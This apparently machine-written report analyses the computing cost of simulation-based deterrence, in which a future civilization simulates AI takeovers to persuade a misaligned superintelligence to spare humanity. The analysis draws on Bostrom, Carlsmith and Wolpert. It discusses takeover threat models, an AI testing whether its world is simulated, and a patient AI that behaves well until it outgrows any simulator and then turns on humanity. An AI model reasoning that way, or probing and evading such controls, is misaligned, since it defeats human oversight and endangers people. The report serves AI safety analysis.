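# The cost of simulating AI takeovers to deter a misaligned superintelligence

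## The deterrence proposal and what its simulations must contain

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended. Some writers on AI safety fear that a sufficiently capable one could take control of the world and kill the people in it, even if only to use the planet for something else. Simulation-based deterrence is a proposal for giving such an AI a reason to spare them. It depends on a possible future in which humanity builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that is aligned, meaning that it shares human aims. The civilization that follows would run many simulations in which a misaligned AI takes over, and would reward the simulated AIs that leave humanity alive. An AI that takes over in reality could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to spare humanity in case it was.

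The simulator is the future civilization that would run the simulations. A takeover history is a simulated course of events in which a society builds a misaligned AI and the AI gains control. Base reality is the world that is not a simulation. Soon after the proposal was made, people began asking whether the simulator would have the resources to run enough convincing takeover histories.

### Nelson's version of 2007

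Rolf Nelson proposed the idea in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He asked readers to imagine two outcomes in 2040. In one, a friendly AI arrives and all is well. In the other, a rogue AI emerges whose only goal is to carry out a calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do so.

Nelson's remedy was to promise publicly that, if the friendly AI came first, he would later ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs, goals and observations. The friendly AI would run the copy until the copy believed it was about to destroy mankind. If the copy went ahead, Nelson would switch it off before it finished its calculation. If it relented and found a harmless way to calculate, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read the promise on the internet could not be sure it was not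 the copy.

According to Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, the plan's weak point is that the rogue AI may not believe that Nelson will ever have a friendly AI at his disposal, or that a friendly AI could model it. On his blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson (2007) called the scheme a possible "last line of defense" and rated its chance of success as small but not negligible. He also acknowledged a precursor, a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga in which a human villain, Dr. Evil, faces a similar threat and, if rational, gives in to it. Nelson listed six ways in which an AI might prove impossible to deter. For example, it might destroy the world before it considered that it could be in a simulation, or its makers might have built in the axiom that it is not in one. All six concern how the AI reasons, what it wants or how fast it acts, and none concerns whether the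 friendly side would have the resources to run the simulation.

Readers of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI risk, had raised that objection by 2010. One pointed out that the plan assumes highly accurate simulations of reality are possible with few resources, and fails if they are not. Another replied that the simulation need not be as detailed as reality, because an AI that has only ever lived inside it has nothing to compare it with, and that the simulator could even delete from the AI's memory any realization that its world was artificial. The first reader answered that such editing requires detailed rules about the AI's inner workings, on top of a simulation of physics. And an AI that concluded that its own universe did not permit detailed simulations with any plausible amount of resources would have reason to think it was not in one.

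Because of this last point, cost matters in two ways. The simulator must have the resources to run the simulations, and the AI must find it plausible that someone could.

The same reader also objected to the reward, because an AI that wants paperclips may not count simulated paperclips as paperclips. In that case, nothing inside the simulation can tempt it.

### Matolcsi's version of 2024

The fullest recent statement of the proposal, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024), avoids that difficulty by rewarding the AI outside the simulation. It starts with a civilization that has aligned its AI and spread through a large part of the reachable universe, which is all the matter and energy that a civilization from Earth could ever reach. The scheme then works as follows.

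1. The simulator spends a small fraction of its resources on a large number of simulated societies, each on the verge of building AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human abilities).
2. In some of them a misaligned AI takes over. At this stage it is a young AI: able to take over the world, but without the time yet to build much more capable successors. The simulation has to be good enough that a young AI cannot tell it from base reality.
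3. The simulator watches what the AI does. The approved conduct is to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise to leave people unharmed. The AI must then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them, and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. The AI must make this change before it becomes very much smarter or better informed, since a more advanced AI might be able to work out whether it is in a simulation.
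5. If the AI complies, the simulator reveals itself and gives the AI ten planets in the outside world, on condition that it does not use them to torture sentient beings. If the AI harms people, or sets about testing whether its world is real before it has bound itself, the simulator stops it. The most it can then expect is a server to run on.

Matolcsi would deduct from the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give the AI two planets if it permanently left some population alive and free, and would add up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants did not object to.

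Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and values every planet equally. By sparing humanity, it gives up one planet if it is in base reality and gains ten if it is in a simulation. If p is the probability it assigns to being in a simulation, sparing humanity is the better choice when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Matolcsi says that ten is a made-up number. He also accepts that leaving Earth intact might mean giving up more than one planet, because the AI would start expanding into space later and lose distant galaxies for good, and the simulator would then have to offer more.

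The fourth step greatly affects how much computation the simulations need, because an early deadline for good conduct allows an early cut-off point, the moment in a takeover history at which the simulator stops the run and judges the AI. The simulator then never has to deceive the far more capable mind that the AI might later become. It also doesn't have to simulate the billion years of human freedom, because its superintelligent advisers examine the commitment that the AI has written into itself and judge whether it will hold. The ban on testing also reduces the computation needed. The tests Matolcsi has in mind include large-scale space colonization, which would force the simulator to produce a much bigger world, and computations chosen because simulating them would take a lot of computing power.

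For the AI, binding itself and all its successors permanently is a hard technical problem, close to the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi allows it as much time as it needs to do this, so the scheme sets no upper limit on how long a takeover history may last.

### What one run must contain

The cost of a run depends on its fidelity, or how closely it matches what the AI would observe in base reality. A takeover history has at least five components.

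- The AI's own thinking. The simulator must run the young AI itself, since the purpose of the run is to see what it chooses. It must also account for the other computers in the AI's world. The If Anyone Builds It site, in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, observes that reality contains radically more computing resources than it takes to run the AI, whereas most games and simulated environments are much smaller than the AI. (The site is the online supplement to a 2025 book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.) If the young AI seizes a data centre and puts it to work, the results have to come from somewhere.
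- The people. The AI will have learned from human writing, and it has to persuade, deceive or overpower human beings in order to take control. Their behaviour must stand up to that degree of attention. Matolcsi would prefer people without any inner experience, or people played by willing actors from outside. If the AI could notice the difference, the simulator would have to create conscious people and give them a good afterlife.
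- The physical surroundings. These include buildings, weather, factories, living things and the laboratories in which the AI might run experiments. Two economies are possible. Coarse-graining means computing large-scale behaviour without computing every small part, as a weather forecast does without following each molecule. On-demand detail means computing the fine structure of a thing only where and when someone in the simulation looks at it.
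- The records of the past. Archives, rocks, genomes and the AI's own training data must agree with one another. They must also explain how the AI came to exist, which, as If Anyone Builds It notes, the real world does plausibly and the world of a computer game such as Minecraft does not. New records accumulate as the run goes on. The site's example is a stock-market trade that the AI makes with its full intelligence: to keep the world consistent, the simulator has to work out how the market responds.
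- The sky. Telescopes and spacecraft must return believable readings. Even in the fallback that Matolcsi mentions, in which biological life evolves and builds AI on real planets, the simulator would surround each planet with fake stars.

The five components may require different amounts of computation. The AI and the people are a limited number of minds, while the surroundings and the sky could be simulated in ever finer detail, with no obvious place to stop. Low estimates of the computation needed for a run usually depend on the assumption that the simulator can leave most of the physical world uncomputed without the AI noticing.

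### The units of cost and the bill

Three quantities measure what a run consumes. The first is the number of operations, or elementary calculations. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is an operation on numbers with a decimal point. The total over the whole run matters more than the speed, because an AI inside a slow simulation slows down along with everything around it and doesn't notice.

The second quantity is memory. The simulator has to store the current state of everything it tracks, and a more detailed world takes more storage for as long as the detail has to persist. The third is energy, which is the number of operations multiplied by the energy each one takes. The result is in joules, so a computation can be compared with the output of a star. These quantities and the matter that goes into the computers make up the running cost. Payment is separate and consists of the resources that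 the simulator gives, after the run, to simulated AIs that spared humanity.

The whole bill fits on one line:

total cost = (number of runs × running cost per run) + payments

A commenter under Matolcsi's post similarly divided the cost into "Base Cost" and "Bribe Cost", and counted decent treatment of everyone in the simulation after it ends as part of the base cost. That upkeep belongs with the running cost because it must be provided whether or not the AI behaves well. If a short simulation has conscious inhabitants who then have a long afterlife, their upkeep could cost more than the simulation itself.

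If each run pays ten planets, the total payment also rises with the number of runs. But the simulator could instead fix the total and divide it among the runs. Matolcsi compares a million runs that pay ten planets each with a single run that pays ten million. Both pay the same total, so the only extra expense of the first is running 999,999 more simulations. He considers the extra simulations "basically free" and worth running, because some AIs might respond to the number of simulated copies and not only to the expected reward.

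This report is about the cost of the simulations. It does not address the moral questions the proposal raises about creating minds to test them, or the questions of decision theory, such as Soares's objection that the number of simulations should not sway an AI that cares about the outside world.

### Three views of the bill

In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq supposed that a mature civilization could fool a newly built AI with a short, low-fidelity simulation, using a small fraction of the resources the AI would need to preserve humanity. He did not mean this as support for the scheme, because a misaligned AI that has won could just as easily simulate young AIs and reward them for ignoring humanity. Humanity might then have to commit a great deal of resources to make its own offer count.

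Others think the proposal would take too many resources, for two different reasons. The reader of 2010 doubted that anyone could produce even one accurate simulation with modest resources. A commenter in 2024 was concerned about the number of simulations: if it takes 100 bits to specify which misaligned AI humanity might build, there are 2^100 candidates, and the simulator would have to simulate and reward every one. The comment gives 2^100 as about 10^33, but it is nearer 10^30. At ten planets each, the rewards would total about 10^31 planets. By the comment's own rough figures, the observable universe has 10^80 protons and the Earth has 10^50 atoms, so there is enough matter for at most 10^30 Earths, and even the corrected total is about ten times too large. This objection assumes that the simulator has to cover every candidate. Matolcsi replies that an AI, whatever its particular goals,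 only has to think it more likely than not that it is in a simulation run by humans.

The third view, Matolcsi's own, is that the cost of running the simulations does not matter because the payments are the real expense. He gives Bushnaq the same answer, arguing that the cost of outbidding humanity, not the cost of computing, would deter a misaligned AI from running rival simulations. His post bases this on a judgement about what an advanced civilization could do and does not estimate the cost of a single run. Still, the comparison favours him because a reward of ten planets is large relative to the cost of any computation. Even if every run used up an entire planet, the payments would be the larger expense as long as more than one in ten simulated AIs earned the full reward.

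## The case that one takeover history is cheap to simulate

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* doesn't include an estimate of the computation needed per run, but an older line of argument provides one. If the simulated world only has to look right to the minds in it, the simulator can count the computation those minds need and treat everything else as a small addition.

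The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). His subject was whether people alive today might be simulated, not misaligned AI. He therefore wanted to know whether an advanced civilization would have enough computing power to run what he called an ancestor-simulation, which reproduces the entire mental history of humankind.

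### Bostrom's estimate

Bostrom multiplied 100 billion humans by 50 years of life each, 30 million seconds in a year, and between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second for each brain. He gave the answer as roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations.

The first three numbers multiply to 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life, so the total should be 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations, about 15 times Bostrom's published figures. The same error appears in an earlier draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom 2001), which gave 10^32 to 10^35 when its inputs multiply to about 15 times as much. That draft also used 3 million seconds in a year, a tenth of the right number. Bostrom corrected the length of the year in the 2003 version and raised the answer tenfold, but did not correct the multiplication.

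Bostrom's conclusion still holds after the correction because the total remains tiny compared with the computing power he considered. He wrote that a computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate the whole mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. The corrected figures raise this to at most 15 millionths. He had already said that an error of several factors of ten would not affect his conclusion.

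The planet-mass figure is a rough estimate from Robert Bradbury's 1999 working manuscript, *Matrioshka Brains*. Bostrom also cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a device the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second, not counting its cooling and power supply. Matching Bradbury's computer would take 10^21 of Drexler's cubes. At one cubic centimetre each, they would fill about a million cubic kilometres, or a millionth of the Earth's volume. So if Drexler's design works, a computer the size of the Earth could reach Bradbury's figure with almost all of its volume left for cooling, power and wiring. The physical limits are much higher still. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated an upper bound of 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer. Bostrom preferred the lower planet-mass figure because it relies only on mechanisms that engineers already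 understand.

### Where the brain figures come from

Nobody has measured how many operations a brain performs, and the question may not have a single answer. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence and consulted more than 30 experts. He considered four ways to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software.

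- Counting signals. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions at which one neuron passes a signal to another. If each receives between 0.1 and 1 signals per second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. The simplest model spends one FLOP on each, to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per signal to cover learning and other complications, and so arrives at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.
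- Scaling up from one part. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the work of the retina takes 10^9 calculations per second and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. This is the low figure in Bostrom's calculation. Recent neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells point to between 10^16 and 10^20 when scaled up, but Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence, partly because they may use much more computation than the retina's job requires.
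- Working from energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a physical law called Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written widely on brain emulation, used these two facts to put a ceiling of about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second on the brain.
- Working from communication. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain's capacity to move information with that of existing computers and obtained 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith did not vet this method.

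He gives most weight to counting signals. He thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough. He puts the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP per second at under 10 percent.

The top of Bostrom's range looks high. It is based on a calculation he published in 1998, which assumed that each synapse carries about 100 signals per second. Carlsmith considers that rate too high because of the brain's limited energy supply. By one estimate he cites, if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 signals per second each, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Replacing 100 signals per second with one in Bostrom's calculation gives about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, close to Carlsmith's preferred figure.

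Both men count synapses, so their estimates share any error in that method, and their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Carlsmith says that neuroscience has no consensus on the matter, that he isn't a neuroscientist, and that his way of finding experts may have favoured people who believe in low numbers. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

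Much higher figures exist for reproducing how a brain works, which is a different task from matching what it can do. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at various levels of detail, and Carlsmith reports their results: 10^15 FLOP per second for a model that follows whole populations of neurons, 10^18 for one that follows the firing of individual neurons, 10^25 for one that tracks the chemistry inside the cells, and 10^43 for one that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules. Most attendees at a workshop on the subject expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP per second.

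A takeover history depends more on what people say and do than on how their brains produce it. The AI normally observes people from the outside, which favours the lower figures. Those figures may be too low if the AI examines living brain tissue closely, or if the simulator decides that the people must be conscious. Carlsmith's measure covers only inputs and outputs, not consciousness. Bostrom assumes that copying a brain's computations in enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses, would suffice for conscious experience, and he acknowledges that this is disputable.

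### The price of one simulated year

A takeover history needs the people alive at the time of the takeover. Take 8 billion of them, each at 10^15 FLOP per second, and run them for one year of 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

8 × 10^9 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP

The planet-mass computer does that much work in a quarter of a billionth of a second, if one of its operations counts as one FLOP. The total is proportional to the brain estimate.

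| FLOP per second for each brain | Basis | One year for 8 billion people | Equivalent time on the planet-mass computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of the range Carlsmith finds plausible | 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP | 2.5 trillionths of a second |
| 10^15 | More likely than not enough | 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP | 0.25 billionths of a second |
| 10^17 | Top of the plausible range | 2.5 × 10^34 FLOP | 25 billionths of a second |
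| 10^21 | Under 10 percent chance that more is necessary | 2.5 × 10^38 FLOP | 0.25 thousandths of a second |
| 10^25 | Chemistry inside the cells | 2.5 × 10^42 FLOP | 2.5 seconds |
| 10^43 | Single molecules | 2.5 × 10^60 FLOP | 80 billion years |

The times in the last column measure a share of the machine's capacity. No planet-sized computer could finish a simulated year in a quarter of a billionth of a second, because light takes about 40 thousandths of a second to cross the Earth and each moment of the simulation depends on the one before. A more realistic simulation would run at the same speed as life. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain, the machine could then run about 10^17 separate worlds of 8 billion people at once.

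Such a computer could easily handle every row but the last, so the wide uncertainty about the brain does not undermine the optimists' conclusion. That conclusion would be in doubt only if the simulator had to track individual molecules, in which case the brains alone could overload the computer.

Memory is harder to dismiss as a constraint. Bostrom says it seems no more of a constraint than processing, but Carlsmith notes that the number of operations is often not the bottleneck in brain modelling. He cites a simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much storage, so his program recalculated the brain's anatomy at every step. Ten thousand terabytes for each of 8 billion people comes to 8 × 10^25 bytes. If a mature technology could store one bit in a hundred carbon atoms,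 this much memory would weigh a little over a tonne. A longer run would need no more memory, provided that the simulator overwrites each state with the next.

### Adding the AI

We can only guess how much hardware an AI would have just after taking over, but the world's total stock of AI chips is a generous upper limit.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* counts each H100 as about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the whole stock could perform 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP per second, or about 4.7 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. A misaligned AI would probably start with much less, since the leading AI companies don't use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, the research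 organization that produced the figures.

One H100 therefore performs about as many operations per second as one brain on Carlsmith's preferred estimate, so simulating 8 billion people takes more than 500 times as much compute as simulating 15 million chips. The ratio is about five if a brain performs 10^13 FLOP per second, and more than 50,000 if it performs 10^17.

A larger stock of chips can reverse the result only if simulating a brain takes little compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that describes a possible course for AI development, predicts the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Simulating an AI that used all of them would take slightly more compute than simulating the people if each brain needs 10^13 FLOP per second, but only about an eightieth as much if each needs 10^15.

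These ratios assume that the simulator can reproduce each FLOP on a simulated chip with one FLOP of its own. It can if it runs the AI's program directly and returns the results. But Bostrom suggests that a simulation may have to represent computers continuously, down to their individual logic elements, because the people in it can check whether a computer has given the right answer. Carlsmith notes that, in general, simulating a chip transistor by transistor takes many more FLOP than the chip performs. If the simulator needed more than about 500 operations to reproduce each FLOP, simulating the AI's hardware would take more compute than the middle estimate for simulating all the people.

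Even at a million operations for each FLOP, simulating a year of the world's AI chips would take the planet-mass computer less than a millionth of a second. But simulating people takes more computation than simulating the AI only if the simulator can use the method that needs less computation, and this comparison leaves out ordinary computers and phones, which Epoch AI's count doesn't include.

### What the low price depends on

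The planet-mass computer is the most speculative part of the argument and the easiest to do without. A cubic metre of Drexler's sugar-cube-sized computers would perform about 10^27 instructions per second. If one instruction does the work of one FLOP, they would simulate a year at the middle estimate in about three days, though their cooling and power supply would take up more room. Drexler's device is only a design, but the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026 could do the same work in about 530 years, ignoring memory and time spent waiting for data.

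The Decoder puts the power demand of all these chips at over 10 gigawatts. Running them for 530 years would take about 1.7 × 10^20 joules, roughly a quarter of the energy humanity now uses in a year. The Sun emits that much in less than a millionth of a second. If simulating a brain takes 10^21 FLOP per second, the run would use about half a second of the Sun's output. A civilization that could collect the light of one star could therefore simulate the minds in a takeover history with a tiny share of its energy, even if computers never became more efficient than today's.

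Bostrom argues that simulating people's surroundings adds little computation. The simulator can omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form, since people observe only a few of their properties. It has to keep simulating visible objects in inhabited places, but it can supply microscopic detail on demand, because an observer with an electron microscope usually has no way to check the image against the rest of the microscopic world. It can also track everyone's beliefs, so that it knows when a person is about to look closely. If it makes a mistake, it can edit the memory of whoever noticed, or go back a few seconds and run them again.

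He estimates that human senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second, while the middle estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. The simulator could therefore use 10 million operations on every bit that reaches a person's senses before the surroundings took as much compute as the people. That seems like plenty for views of streets and rooms.

How much physical detail a simulation can leave out depends on who is observing it. Bostrom requires that simulated humans, behaving in normal human ways, notice nothing irregular. An AI that has taken over could read every camera and laboratory instrument on Earth at once, compare the results and remember them all, so the simulator would have to generate more detail and keep it far more consistent. Bostrom's methods for repairing mistakes also work poorly for this purpose. A simulator that edits the AI's memory whenever the AI becomes suspicious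 is no longer observing what an AI in base reality would do. Rerunning the last few seconds is less intrusive, but it helps only if the simulator recognizes the suspicion in time. The estimate of 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP is best read as the compute needed to simulate the minds in a takeover history. It covers the whole run only if simulating the physical world for an AI takes nearly as little compute as Bostrom thinks it takes for people.

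The length of the run matters less, as long as the AI stays small. Ten years take ten times as much computation as one, and the time that Matolcsi's scheme allows the AI for rewriting its own code would be manageable even if it ran to centuries. Simulating the past need not take much computation either. To make the world's history believable, the simulator might have to work out what earlier generations did and wrote, and at worst it could simulate all of them. Bostrom's 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life are about what the present population would live through in 600 years, so simulating every human mind in history would take about 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP at the middle estimate, or 0.15 millionths of a second on the planet-mass computer. This figure excludes fossils, rocks and genomes.

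A longer run does change the size of the AI. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year from its January 2026 level, simulating the chips would take as much computation as simulating the people within about six years, assuming 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain. Bostrom similarly wrote in a footnote that simulating machines might eventually take more computation than simulating nervous systems. An AI that controlled the world's factories could reach that point sooner, and from then on the size of the human population would be a poor guide to how much computation the run needs.

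## The claim that a simulator must out-compute the mind it simulates

A familiar objection to simulation-based deterrence is that simulating a mind requires more computing power than the mind has, and that a superintelligence would soon grow to have more than anyone could supply.

### The argument for the claim

After taking over, a capable AI would build computers and use them to design better machines, make plans and interpret experiments. It would act on the results, so the simulator couldn't replace them with plausible noise. If the AI covered a simulated planet with computers, the simulator would need about a planet's worth of real ones to do the same work. However many computers the simulator had, a large enough AI would need more. If the AI grew past that point and its computers still gave correct answers, it could conclude that it was in base reality. A patient AI might therefore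 behave well for a few thousand years while it expanded, then turn on humanity once its computers performed, say, 10^60 operations per second, too many for any plausible civilization to simulate.

The published versions of the claim mostly concern whole universes. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) lists, among the constraints on any universal simulation, that nobody can simulate the universe at full scale from within. One reason is that a computer with n bits has only 2^n possible states, so a computer that is only part of a finite universe has too few states to hold an exact record of the whole. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) argues from the physical limits of computation that even a very advanced civilization would have to approximate its own past, because it could not reproduce every physical event. *Computation Without a Simulator*,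 an essay on LessWrong, instead makes a claim about logic, that a simulated universe would run on "a more powerful formal system" (a set of axioms and rules of proof), which could settle questions that nobody inside could settle.

To simulate a takeover, the simulator needs to model only a small part of a world. It can approximate much of that part, but it can't approximate the AI's own computation in the same way. Whether the simulator must "out-compute" the AI depends on whether the term refers to speed, total operations, memory or intelligence.

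### Speed

The simulator doesn't need a faster computer than the AI has, because time inside the simulation is also simulated. *Causal Universes*, an essay on time travel in simulated worlds, distinguishes the order of events as the inhabitants see it from "the linear time of the simulating computer". The simulator can pause a run for a century, or return to a saved state and continue differently, without the inhabitants noticing.

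A computer can simulate an AI that performs more operations per second than it does, but the simulation runs slower than real time. If the computer performs 10^36 operations per second and the AI performs 10^42, each simulated second takes about 12 days and each simulated year takes a million years. A civilization that expects to last for billions of years might accept that. The delay would be a bigger problem for the outside actors who might play the humans in Matolcsi's scheme, because they would have to live at the speed of the simulation. That might be possible for minds running on computers but not for people with biological bodies.

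### Operations and memory

The claim is largely right about the total number of operations. If the AI runs a program of 10^30 steps and uses the answer, the simulator has to obtain the same answer. It may be able to use a quicker method or skip steps that make no difference, but neither is guaranteed.

The simulator may also need more steps than the AI's own computers would. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other machine once it has a description of that machine. Looking up what the other machine would do at each step adds overhead, but Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed in 1966 that this overhead can be modest. On the standard theoretical model, a universal machine can imitate t steps of another machine in a number of steps proportional to t × log t. When t is 10^48, the logarithm (to base 2) is only about 160. There is also a fixed multiplier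 that depends on the two machines. A simulator with hardware similar to the AI's could run the AI's programs directly with almost no overhead, while one that reproduced every transistor might need thousands of times as much computation as the original. Hennie and Stearns's result is an upper bound for a good method of imitation, so the simulator might need fewer steps.

The simulator can't always save most of the work by finding a shortcut, because some computations don't have one. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, first proved by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, which shows that a computer with substantially more time can solve problems that no program can solve in the shorter time. For example, some problems can be solved in about n^3 steps, where n is the length of the input, but not in about n^2. The proof constructs such a problem using a program D, which reads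 the text of another program, runs that program on that same text for an allotted number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. If a program always finished within the allotted steps and matched D on every input, then when given its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

The theorem guarantees that some computations have no large shortcut, but it doesn't establish that the AI's computations are among them. It also concerns how the work grows across all possible inputs, whereas the simulator faces only the inputs that come up in one run. The simulator can also read the AI's memory. If the AI multiplies two large primes and asks its computers to factor the product, the simulator can copy the primes from memory instead of searching for them.

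The physicist Stephen Wolfram has proposed a broader principle, computational irreducibility, which holds that for many systems, finding the outcome can't take much less work than following every step. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, yet the central cell's sequence of colours looks random. Wolfram based the principle mainly on computer experiments, and it isn't a general theorem about such systems. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut to finding the central cell's colour after many steps.

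If the AI's reasoning is irreducible, the simulator has to run it to learn what the AI decides. That takes about as many operations as the AI itself would use, plus any overhead, so the simulator doesn't need vastly more computation than the AI. It also doesn't need to simulate the atoms in the AI's chip to reproduce its calculations exactly.

Memory is similar, in that the simulator has to keep whatever the AI has stored and may read again, unless it can recompute the data, which saves memory but takes more operations. Some data will take up less space in the simulator's memory than in the AI's. For example, the AI might be unable to compress a long series of instrument readings that looks random to it, but if the simulator generated the readings from a short formula, it can store the formula and regenerate them.

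### Wolpert's results

A simulator need not be a more powerful kind of computer than anything inside its simulation, at least as a matter of logic. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, treats a universe as an environment plus a computer whose memory can grow as needed. Universe A simulates universe B if, for every starting state of B and every length of time, A's computer can be started so that it eventually halts with B's correct future state in its memory.

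Wolpert proves that one universe can simulate another if two conditions hold. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, must be able to calculate how the simulated universe changes, and the simulating universe must be able to carry out any calculation that a Turing machine can. A universe that meets both conditions can even simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation. To avoid an endless series of descriptions that each contain another, Wolpert uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, a 1938 result that lets a program obtain and use its own text.

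Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) also reports that, on Wolpert's definition, a simulation inside another doesn't have to be computationally weaker than the one above it, and an infinite chain of simulations is consistent. Many people believe that each level must be weaker, so that any chain must end. Wolpert's results also count against the argument in *Computation Without a Simulator*, since a universe that simulates itself is not running on a system more powerful than itself.

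Wolpert's work removes an objection of principle to simulating a takeover history, but it does not change the number of operations the simulator must perform. He sets no limit on how long the computer takes or how far its memory grows. He says he is concerned only with logical possibility, not with what the laws of physics allow, and that cosmology might prevent our universe from meeting the second condition. His self-simulating universe is therefore compatible with the argument that part of a finite universe can't hold an exact record of the whole.

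### Growth and the cut-off point

That number depends mostly on how large the AI becomes before the simulator stops the run. Suppose the AI begins with 10^22 operations per second, a little less than the world's stock of AI chips could perform in January 2026, and doubles its computing power every month. At that rate, its computing power would grow 4,096-fold in a year, whereas the world's stock tripled in 2025.

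To match the planet-mass computer in Bostrom's calculation, which performs 10^42 operations per second, the AI's speed would have to grow by a factor of 10^20. If it doubled every month, this would take 66.4 doublings, or about five and a half years. If it only tripled each year, it would take 42 years. With monthly doubling, the AI's total computation up to any date roughly equals 1.44 months of work at its speed on that date. Assuming no overhead, the simulator would have to supply the following amounts of computation.

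| Cut-off point | AI's operations per second | AI's total operations | Equivalent time on the planet-mass computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^32 | 0.16 billionths of a second |
| 24 months | 1.7 × 10^29 | 6.4 × 10^35 | 0.64 millionths of a second |
| 36 months | 6.9 × 10^32 | 2.6 × 10^39 | 2.6 thousandths of a second |
| 48 months | 2.8 × 10^36 | 1.1 × 10^43 | 11 seconds |
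| 60 months | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4.4 × 10^46 | 12 hours |
| 66.4 months | 10^42 | 3.8 × 10^48 | 44 days |

The last month accounts for half of the final total and the last ten months for 99.9 percent of it. If the simulator stops the run after a year, the AI will have needed less computation than the 8 billion people around it, on the middle estimate for the brain, but its total will be more than 10^16 times as large if the simulator waits until it reaches 10^42 operations per second. Overhead matters much less than when the simulator stops the run. An overhead of 1,000 is equivalent to ten doublings, so the AI outgrows a given computer only ten months sooner.

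A civilization with many planets could run even the simulation in the last row of the table. One planet-mass computer would be busy for 44 days and then free for other work, whereas the payment of ten planets is permanent. The claim becomes a serious objection when the AI spreads further. Ten more doublings would require about a thousand planet-mass computers, and 10^60 operations per second would require 10^18 of them, which is more mass than all the stars in our galaxy contain. At that level of technology, the patient AI would have to colonize other galaxies, which would take millions of years rather than a few thousand. More efficient computers would reduce the mass it needed, but the simulator could use the same designs.

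*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* puts the cut-off point long before that, so an AI that expands before deciding has already failed. Matolcsi accepts that an AI in base reality will grow more confident that its world is real as it conquers more of it, since a simulator would be unlikely to create so large a world, but the commitment is already in place by then.

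The scheme still needs a limit on growth, and the rules leave it vague. Growth matters more than the unlimited time that Matolcsi allows for binding. An AI that stayed at 10^25 operations per second for a thousand years would perform about 3 × 10^35 operations, half as many as the doubling AI performs in two years. But an AI could reasonably say that it needs more computing power to bind itself safely. The simulator would have to decide how much expansion to tolerate, and an AI in base reality, with no simulator to ask, would have to guess the limit.

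### An AI that tries to strain the simulator

Matolcsi's ban on testing covers calculations that a young AI chooses because they would take a lot of compute to simulate. In a footnote, he adds that he is "skeptical it could do very expensive things without leaving the planet".

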